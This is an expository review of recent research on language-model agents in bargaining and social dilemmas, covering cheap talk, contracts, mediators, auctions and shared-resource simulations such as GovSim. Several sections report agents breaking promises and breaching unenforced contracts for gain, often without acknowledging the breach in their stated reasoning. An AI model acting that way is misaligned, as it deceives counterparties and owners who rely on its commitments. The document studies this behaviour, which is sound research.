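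*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) is a cleaner test of cheap talk, because its agents read each other's one-sentence messages before every move. Four small open-weight models played ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. With messages, both players chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and earned more on average. Agents also changed their move between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages, compared with 63.8% without them.

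Much of that second effect came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched moves almost every round when there were no messages. Pairs often alternated between both cooperating and both defecting, which in the prisoner's dilemma earned them an average of 2 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating. They did this even in a game where cooperating was each player's best move whatever the other did, so messages were partly correcting an error rather than settling a conflict of interest. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 percentage points in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon, the other two models.

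### When breaking a promise pays

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured promise-keeping directly instead of inferring it from peaceful outcomes, which agents might have reached without promises. They gave nine models the rules of a one-shot game, told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked for its actual move. Breaking a promise carried no penalty.

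One of the six games is a public goods game in which three players have 5 tokens each, and the common fund grows by half before being split equally. If all three promise 5 tokens and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one player breaks the promise and contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each. Breaking the promise gains the player 2.5 tokens and reduces the group's total by 2.5.

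The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, ranging from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these breaches did no harm, because the scenarios covered every possible set of announcements, including a group of fishermen promising to catch so much that the lake's fish population collapses. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

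An agent that ignored its own promises would break about 67% of them, if each game counts equally. It would match its promise by chance half the time in the three games with two options, and one time in six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its promises at every group size, as if they had no effect on its choices. The average for all nine models is only about ten points lower.

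However, the experimenters wrote the promises, and the prompt told the models to maximize their payout. A model might be more likely to keep a promise it had made itself, though Shi and colleagues expect that models would break those too. They had GPT-5.1 grade the explanations for 20,428 broken promises, and most models' explanations usually did not acknowledge that the model was breaking its promise. This is weak evidence of what caused the breaches, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. But it fits the finding that agents who could see each other's projects still broke agreements almost as often as those who could not, which led Yao and colleagues to call for systems that help agents keep track of their commitments.

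Agents also break contracts they negotiated themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a customer and a supplier agreed on a catering contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over several weeks, with uncertain prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Nobody enforced the contract. Agents breached it against cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and they kept doing so when the contracts became easier to satisfy, so bad luck with deliveries can't explain most of the breaches.

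### Instructions to keep a commitment

Breaches fell considerably, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of episodes, when Sajja and colleagues told agents not to defect or described institutional incentives to comply. Researchers have tried a similar approach in simulations of shared resources, using prompts that ask for moral reasoning. But the agents that kept their contracts earned significantly less. An owner who cares only about profit would leave the instruction out, unless customers could check for it and refused to deal with agents that lacked it.

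"Don't breach the contract" is also an easy instruction to understand. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried a harder one in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent withdraws from a market. Bob can tell his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, carrying out the threat doesn't harm Bob's business. This is the surrogate goal described earlier, and it works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often.

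An agent with a surrogate goal responds to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. In 101 scenarios, a prompt that explained this policy produced the intended responses much less accurately than two other methods. One was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The other split the task into three separate requests to the model: decide whether the message contains a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The last request doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't discount the threat on the grounds that no real harm would follow. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, and a current model might follow the plain prompt better. The tests also measured only how closely agents followed the policy, not whether fewer negotiations failed.

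A prompt can change what an agent writes without changing what it does. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) shows this in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values an item at 30. If it bids 25 and the best rival bid is 20, it wins and pays 20, as it would with a bid of 30. If the best rival bid is 28, it loses an item it could have bought for 28. A bid of 25 is therefore dominated, meaning that it never does better than a bid of 30 and sometimes does worse.

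Four older models mostly bid too low. Zhu and colleagues added various prompts and compared the models' short written plans with their bids. In the table, the bid error is the average distance in dollars between the bid and the item's value to the bidder.

| What the added prompt did | Plans with the targeted language | Bid error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked the bidder to identify and rule out dominated bids | 0% → 20.5% | 3.24 → 2.88 |
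| Asked for the worst case of each possible bid | 2.0% → 43.0% | 3.24 → 3.07 |
| Explained that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 0% → 0% | 3.20 → 1.95 |
| Laid out what happens if you win or lose | 33.0% → 32.7% | 3.20 → 1.29 |

Asking the models for dominated bids made them talk about dominance, but their bids changed only slightly, and that change could easily be due to chance. The two prompts that improved the bids supplied the useful fact instead of asking for more reasoning, and the models hardly repeated that fact in their plans. Those improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons but narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 prompts in the study.

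Bidders in an auction don't negotiate or make promises, but a precommitment prompt could fail in the same way, by filling an agent's reasoning with talk of commitment without changing its offers. Similarly, Cosentino and colleagues found that written trade plans in the car-sale negotiations made individual turns look more strategic but didn't make the deals more efficient. Researchers testing a precommitment prompt therefore need to compare the offers that agents make and accept with and without it.

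### How a commitment can cause a breakdown

Even if agents keep every commitment, the ability to commit can make breakdowns more likely. Suppose two agents divide 100. Before they meet, each decides whether to commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible, without seeing the other's choice. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If both commit, their demands total 120 and they get nothing. The table shows what one agent receives.

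| | The other commits | The other stays flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit to 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Stay flexible | 40 | 50 |

If one agent expects the other to be flexible, it should commit, and if it expects the other to commit, it should stay flexible. When neither knows what to expect, the natural solution is a symmetric mixed equilibrium. Each agent commits with the same probability p, and p is such that neither can gain by changing its own choice. This requires both options to pay equally well on average:

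- Committing pays 60(1 − p).
- Staying flexible pays 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p.

Setting 60 − 60p equal to 50 − 10p gives 50p = 10, so p is 0.2. The talks fail when both agents commit, which happens in 4% of games (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

If the committed demand is instead 80, a flexible agent facing it gets 20. An agent that commits gets 80(1 − p) on average, and one that stays flexible gets 20p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 30p. The two are equal when 50p = 30, so p is 0.6 and 36% of games fail. The larger demand makes commitment more attractive because an agent gains 30 instead of 10 by committing against a flexible partner, and loses 20 instead of 40 by committing against a committed one.

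Neither agent benefits from this option. Each earns 48 on average when the demand is 60 and 32 when it is 80, compared with 50 if neither could commit. The game also has equilibria without breakdowns, in which one agent always commits and the other always yields. But the agents then need some way of knowing who will yield, and both would rather commit. These percentages follow from the rules of the game and the assumption that players calculate perfectly, so they are not estimates of how often language models would clash.

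A commitment that exists only in a prompt might cause fewer clashes, because an agent that sees the talks failing may abandon it. But a partner who expects this has less reason to yield, so the commitment also wins fewer concessions.

### Commitments that fit together

The clash occurs because each agent fixes its demand regardless of what the other has fixed. Suppose an agent instead commits to split equally with anyone who has made the same commitment, and to demand 60 from everyone else. Two such agents reach a deal and get 50 each. If one switched to being flexible, it would get 40, and if it switched to an unconditional demand for 60, it would get nothing, so neither has a reason to switch.

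This requires each agent to verify what the other has committed to. Programs that read each other's code can do this, but agents exchanging messages generally can't. As with Tennenholtz's program, a small difference in wording could also make two equally fair agents demand 60 from each other. If the other agent has already committed unconditionally to demanding 60, both get nothing. Under a milder version, the agent could give in to that demand, which would save the deal but reward the unconditional commitment.

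Conditions are also useful after the agents have made a deal. Sajja and colleagues describe a "rational conditional complier", which keeps a contract as long as it sees the other side keeping it, and after a breach does whatever best protects its own interests. In a contract with weekly deliveries and payments, a customer following this rule stops paying soon after the supplier cheats. The rule protects a buyer much less if he pays 460 for a machine up front, because he has nothing left to withhold by the time he discovers the breach.

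Agents can also commit to a procedure instead of a demand. For example, both could agree to let a coin toss decide who gets 60 and who gets 40. Each then gets 50 on average, no game fails, and the agents don't have to agree about which of them deserves more.

But an optimistic agent may refuse the coin toss, as an optimistic driver in Chicken might. If it believes that the other will commit only 10% of the time, it expects 54 from committing to 60, which is more than the 50 it expects from the toss. If both agents are this optimistic, they both commit and get nothing. Agents can also disagree about which procedure is fair, as when one wants an equal split and the other wants a split in proportion to what each contributed.

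In the attack-or-wait game, one GPT-5 agent proposed that any agent wanting to end the peace announce it one period in advance, so that both could attack together. If both sides followed this procedure, neither would have to fear a surprise attack. But an agent would get its best outcome by promising to give warning and then attacking without it, and nothing in the game prevented that. Procedures therefore need enforcement too, unless following them is already in each side's interest.

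Surrogate goals come closer to meeting that condition. Committing an agent never to give in to threats would lower Alice's chance of success, and she might respond with her own commitment. A surrogate goal leaves her chance of success unchanged, so Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it doesn't harm her and that Bob doesn't have to estimate how strong her position is. But he must convince her that his agent really cares about burned money. If the goal is only a line in a prompt, and agents follow such prompts imprecisely, Alice has good reason to keep threatening Bob's business instead.

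## Do binding contracts and mediators help?

The other side can't be sure that an agent will act on a promise or a line in its prompt. The rules of a game can remove that doubt by enforcing a contract, which sets payments between the players depending on what they do, or by letting players delegate their moves to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. Other mediators can only suggest a settlement, which either side can refuse.

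### Repairing a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Now the game has a mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects | The other delegates |
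| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A player who delegates never scores less than one who defects, and scores 1 more if the other player delegates too. Delegating is safe because the mediator cooperates only if both players delegate. If it also cooperated for a lone delegator, the other player could defect and get 3, leaving the delegator with 0.

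A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays 2 to the other. A lone defector now gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. A player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 in the original game.

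The contract takes effect only if both players sign it. Tewolde and colleagues, who tested contracts and mediators in *CoopEval*, cite a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie to explain why consent matters. Payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to them without the other's agreement.

### Four dilemmas and six models

The experiment used four social dilemmas. In each, everyone does better if all cooperate, but at least one player gains by defecting when the others cooperate.

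| Game | What the players choose | All cooperate | All defect | Best payoff from defecting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 2 each | 1 each | 3 |
| Public goods (three players) | Keep 1 point, or put it in a fund that grows by half and is split equally | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Name a number from 2 to 5; the lower number earns itself plus 2, and the other player gets that number minus 2 | 5 each | 2 each | 6 |
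| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest 4 more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns | 10 each | 4 each | 20 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players who name the same number each receive that amount. A player who names 4 when the other names 5 receives 6, so each wants to name a number just below the other's. This reasoning leads both down to 2.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They ran every combination of the six against each other three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

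The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would play for each possible number of delegating players, or a contract by setting a payment for each action. The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Under a winning mediator, each agent could delegate or play for itself. A winning contract needed every player's signature, and the agents chose their actions afterwards.

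Two comparison mechanisms needed no enforcement. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents met new partners each round and saw their partners' records. A fuller version also showed whom those partners had played and how those opponents had behaved before.

### The theorem

In theory, all these mechanisms can work. The original game may have an outcome, such as mutual defection, in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers another outcome to this one, mediation and contracts can both support the preferred outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans that no player would want to abandon at any point in the game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can do so too if another round is likely enough.

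In the proof for mediation, every player proposes the same conditional mediator, votes only for it, and delegates to it if it wins. If another mediator wins, everyone defects. If a player refuses to delegate to the agreed mediator, the others defect, so no player can gain by refusing. The proof for contracts uses an agreement under which each player who follows the plan collects a large sum from every other player. When everyone follows the plan, the payments cancel out.

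Under the theorem, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If everyone else rejects the contract and defects, a player can do no better than to defect too, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

### What the agents achieved

The next table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The single-game columns are calculated from the average points Tewolde and colleagues report.

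| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
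| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts did best overall, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma the two were practically tied, and in the trust game repetition beat both.

Mediation may have done poorly in the public goods game because one player who doesn't delegate wipes out the others' gain. If two players delegate and the third keeps its point, a mediator that contributes for the two earns them 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognized in its reasoning that delegating was the best move, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Under a signed contract, by contrast, a player who defects by mistake pays the others, who still gain from contributing.

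Reputation failed largely because agents often defected from the start. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Agents then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. A few early defections could therefore reduce cooperation in later rounds between agents that had never met before.

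Contracts were less successful in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate, so the players only need to be confident that the others will. Universal cooperation pays 5. Average payoffs were 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve this coordination problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

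### Removing the weaker performers

An owner whose agent earns little will probably switch to a better one. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more than average. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediation or contracts. With no mechanism they fell to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the model most willing to cooperate, earned the least and disappeared.

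The same selection pressure thus had opposite effects. With a good mechanism, cooperating earns more, so selection favors the models that cooperate. Most of the remaining losses under mediation and contracts therefore seem to come from mistakes by weaker models rather than from clever exploitation. Repetition's result is perhaps more surprising, since repetition needs no mediator, contract or enforcer.

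A model's early success could depend on partners that later disappeared. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen began with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest.

The simulation only changes how common each of the six models is. The models don't learn from their losses, and no new model built to exploit the others enters. A payoff of 1.00 therefore shows that the best of these six cooperate with each other under the mechanism, but not that cooperation would survive against every competitor.

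### Did the agents write good rules?

A bad mediator or contract can leave defection as the better choice, so Tewolde and colleagues also checked the models' proposals. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for every player to delegate to the mediator. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of those games, as did Qwen's in one and GPT-5.2's in the other.

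Under a stricter test, a contract must make cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others do. In the public goods game 94% of proposals passed, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. The trust game was harder. Claude's contracts made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. One difficulty is that the players have different roles but a contract must set the same payment for both. The investor gains from investing if the other player will share, but the other player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so the payment has to be large enough to offset that gain.

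The agents needed only one good proposal and enough votes for it, so they didn't all have to write good rules. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, except for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. Once a contract had won the vote, all players signed it even more often.

### Unequal payoffs under contracts

The averages hide large differences between models.

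| | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. The contracts set the same payment for every player, so the payments cancel when all cooperate, and the unequal earnings must have come from games in which the players acted differently. For example, if a contract sets a payment of 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector ends up with −2 and the cooperator with 5. Gemini may have gained in this way from partners that defected when they shouldn't have.

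Claude's low score comes from the public goods game alone. It scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in the other three games, but in this one it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78 points in the same game, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared as GPT-4o and Qwen became less common. The margin of error on Claude's average is 0.62 points, so a few games with very large payments could account for much of the loss.

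Still, a binding contract can leave a party worse off than no contract, even when it raises the total payoff. In 24 comparisons with the unmodified game, one for each model in each game, average payoffs rose in all 24 under mediation and in 23 under contracts. The exception was Claude in the public goods game. A mediator can only choose among the moves the game already allows, but a contract can create payments of any size, so an agent that signs carelessly can lose more than was originally at stake.

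### Contracts between unequal partners

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave agents more to disagree about. Two players cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching color for each square. One starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each has 2 green. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip. Otherwise, the player gets nothing.

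On some boards each player needs two chips from the other. On "asymmetric" boards the red player can finish alone, but the blue player needs at least one red chip. If red finishes by the shortest route without trading, it keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70, while blue scores 0. If blue needs one red chip and gives two blue ones for it, red scores 75 and blue 65. Red could also ask for more, since blue is better off with almost any trade that lets it finish.

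Without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. They failed to pay 32% of the time, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate a contract before the first move that named the squares each would pay for. Software transferred the chips for those squares automatically, and a player lost all its points if it no longer had a chip it had promised. Average joint scores rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

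Whether a contract helped depended on its form. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with the software-enforced one. The rate fell to 46% when the contract was in ordinary language and another model judged each turn whether it covered a move. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few, so the players still had to trade. But agents with an ordinary-language contract proposed half as many further arrangements. When they declined one, they cited the contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with the software-enforced version. An incomplete contract can therefore cause breakdowns if agents treat it as complete.

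On asymmetric boards, the software-enforced contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player's owner therefore has little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger agents failed to spot trades that would have benefited them and settled for balanced terms. About half of these contracts assigned each player the same number of squares.

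A third kind of contract, in which players promised each other points for reaching the goal, produced far more lopsided terms. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was promised any points. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. The same models bargained toward different splits on the same boards, depending on what the contract let them exchange.

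Each of these games was between copies of the same model, and most boards were run only once. The six models tested were not among the strongest of 2026, and stronger agents might exploit their advantage more aggressively.

### Mediators that suggest a settlement

In most human disputes, a mediator listens, proposes terms, and leaves the decision to the parties, with no power to act for them or fine them. There is much less evidence on language models in this role.

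In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that mediators intervene before the talks, when each owner chooses which model to send. They took average payoffs from GLEE, a large collection of bargaining games between language models, and treated the choice among 13 models as a game between two owners. If each owner picks the best reply to the other's choice, the first sends Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second sends Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The owners' payoffs are then about 0.047 and 0.026, or 0.073 in total.

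A platform that allowed only Google's Gemini models, minus one outdated version, would raise this total by about 11%. If the outdated version stayed on the list, both owners might choose it, and the total would then be lower than without mediation. A platform could instead recommend a pair of models and give each owner a voucher if both complied. This would raise the total by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost the platform about 10% of the original total.

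These figures are calculations, and no agents bargained under either scheme. The calculations assume that owners know the average payoffs and respond to them perfectly. They cover only the total, and Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that an owner who does well without mediation may do worse with it. The two researchers suggest that designers could require a mediator to leave nobody worse off.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant controlled trial of a mediator that joins the conversation. It uses six cases adapted from Harvard Law School's negotiation training materials, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties. The talks had either no mediator, a simple mediator, or a "social" one that looked for misunderstandings, anger and faulty reasoning before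 choosing how to intervene. GPT-4.1 played both mediators in the main comparison.

A separate GPT-4.1 judge scored how much the parties agreed on each topic. The table shows the rise in this score, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten, averaged over 30 conversations per condition.

| How the parties were told to behave | No mediator | Simple mediator | Social mediator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
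| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding contentious topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

In relative terms, the social mediator helped most when the parties were most stubborn. Both mediators made things worse on this measure when the parties avoided difficult topics. Liu and colleagues think that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. They also found that agreement often dropped right after a good intervention, sometimes because the mediator had brought a hidden disagreement into the open. Exposing the disagreement could lead to a sounder deal later, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

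The score also combines acceptance of the proposed terms with things like shared goals and a cooperative tone, so a mediator could raise it by making the parties more polite, without producing more deals. The trial doesn't report how many talks ended in a contract, how much the parties gained, or who got what. Human annotators agreed with the judge 91% of the time about which of two passages showed more agreement, which supports using the score to measure agreement but not surplus.

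*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) comes closer to counting deals because it records whether the simulated disputants say they accept the final outcome. It also rates their satisfaction and the risk that they will go to court. One of its comparisons, on 100 cases, varies whether strategies adapt during the mediation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having a mediator.

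The best evidence for efficiency gains still comes from the mediator in Erdogan and colleagues' resource-trading game, which came close to the maximum total when it knew both sides' private values.

### When the parties dispute the outcome itself

The most successful tests of mediators and contracts use games with an obvious outcome to aim for. In all four *CoopEval* dilemmas, one outcome gives every player the same payoff and the group its highest total. The experiment's rules also prevented favoritism, since a mediator had to play the same action for everyone who delegated, and payments under a contract canceled out when everyone cooperated. The agents only had to find a way to reach an outcome they all preferred to mutual defection.

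Bargainers usually face many such outcomes and disagree about which to choose. Tewolde and colleagues give an example of a contract that leaves this question open. One player can take an action that pays him 0 and the other player 10, or an action that pays him 1 and her 0. Without a contract, he takes the second. If she signs a contract to pay him 5 for taking the first, each gets 5. But any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both better off than having no contract, so they still have to haggle over the amount, just as the buyer and seller of the machine do.

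The theorem also leaves open which split the players will choose. When Alice and Bob divide 100 and both demand everything, they get nothing, and neither can gain by changing only their own demand, so this failure is an equilibrium. A suitable mediator or contract can then support an equal split, but also 90/10 or 10/90. Alice might propose a mediator that gives her 90, Bob one that gives him 90, and each might vote only for their own. The software in *CoopEval* would break the tie at random. Without such a rule, each could refuse to delegate to the other's mediator, and they would still disagree about the split.

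These experiments also assume reliable enforcement, because software carried out every payment. But many goods can't be transferred without losing value, and a program can't check every clause of a written contract. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a scripted buyer offers the full asking price but slips an extreme term, such as a right to refunds for a century, into the part of the contract that the software doesn't check. Even an honest contract may be a poor one, and perfect enforcement would still hold the parties to it. In the same study's 160 tasks, Claude's agreements came close to the largest possible joint gain only 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4's only 14.5%.

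These limits are serious, but some bargaining fails only because nobody enforces the deal. If the buyer and seller of the machine agree on the price but don't trust each other, a service that holds the money until the machine arrives would save their trade. Contracts can also help when the parties are unequal and the terms are open to dispute, as they were in the board game. Agents there formed contracts in 86% of games on average, and software-enforced contracts raised the total.

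A mediator can also help the parties choose an outcome, sometimes without the power to enforce it. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two owners must pick a format for their agents' messages. If both pick free-form language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both pick a structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If they pick different formats, each loses 2. Without guidance, the symmetric solution is for each owner to pick its favorite with probability 7/12. They then choose different formats about 51% of the time, and each earns about 0.92 on average.

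If a mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both owners, they never clash and each gets 4 on average. Neither has a reason to ignore the recommendation, because an owner who departs from it alone loses 2. This would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting whatever the mediator recommends. Recommendations can therefore be enough when the parties mainly need to match their choices, but a prisoner's dilemma needs delegation, enforced payments or a continuing relationship.

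The coin could also be biased. Both owners would still follow a mediator that recommended free-form language 90% of the time, which would give the first owner 4.8 on average and the second 3.2. Even the second owner would much prefer this to having no mediator. But whoever sets the odds decides the split, so two owners who both want a mediator may still fail to agree on one.

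## What have shared-resource simulations and contests shown?

Contracts need someone to enforce them, and mediators need someone to run them. People who share a fishery or a pasture often have no such help, so they have to agree on limits and keep to them on their own. Researchers have tested whether groups of language-model agents can do the same. A group that destroys its own resource is a clear case of bargaining failure, because every member would have earned more under a common limit.

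### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents, all copies of the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river but keep the same arithmetic.

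The group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it, so each agent can catch 10 tons when the lake is full. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each has then caught 32 tons, compared with 120 if they had kept to 10 a month for the whole year.

Each agent still has a reason to take slightly more than its share. One extra ton caught now leaves two fewer tons in the lake next month. If the group then restores the stock by catching two tons less and shares the cut equally, the agent that overfished gives up 0.4 tons and is still 0.6 tons ahead, while the other four lose 0.4 tons each.

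Piatti and colleagues measured survival time (the number of months before collapse) and survival rate (the share of runs that last all 12 months). They ran each model 15 times across the three versions. GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. Most of the other models used up the resource within a month or two. These models are now old, so the results are more useful for studying why groups fail than for judging current systems.

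A group can also survive but do badly. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. GPT-4o's groups lasted the full year in all three runs, but each agent caught an average of only 71 tons out of a possible 120 because the agents fished too little.

### Did the groups fail through greed or error?

Piatti and colleagues argue that most collapses happened because the models could not foresee the effects of their own catches. They gave each model short test problems, including one where it had to choose a sustainable catch without talking to anyone. Scores on that problem accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, although no model chose correctly more than 30% of the time.

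Discussion partly offset this weakness. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22%. Discussion could do little for the weakest models because agents first talk after the first catch, and by then those models had often emptied the lake.

Curvo and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation so well. They replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and the agents have to remove it, but kept the mathematics the same. Of the 11 models they tested on both versions, three always survived the year at the lake and eight always survived it in the house. In every run, Llama-2-13B depleted the lake in the first month but kept the house livable for all 12 months.

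Bad arithmetic can't be the whole problem, because it should have made the models fail at both the lake and the house. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also noticed that agents in the house talked about taking turns, while agents at the lake never did, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing that people rotate chores. If so, the models succeeded in the house by following a familiar habit that happened to suit the problem, and a group that manages one shared resource well could still ruin another.

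### "What if everybody did that?"

The best-known remedy tested in GovSim is universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's catch rose by 29 tons.

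In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, adding the sentence let GPT-4o-mini's groups survive all 12 months instead of one. It also raised GPT-4o's catch from 71 tons to 116, although GPT-4o's groups were already surviving without it. A simpler explanation than a moral reminder is that the sentence contains the largest sustainable catch, which the agents were supposed to work out themselves. A moral reminder might explain why greedy agents took less, but it doesn't easily explain why cautious agents took more.

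*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of prompts and also found that the universalization prompt helped mainly because it included a number. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the universalization sentence out of its version of GovSim because it would give agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce. The prompt thus seems to work much like the auction prompts that improved bids by supplying a useful fact. It corrects an error, and there is little evidence that it makes agents less selfish.

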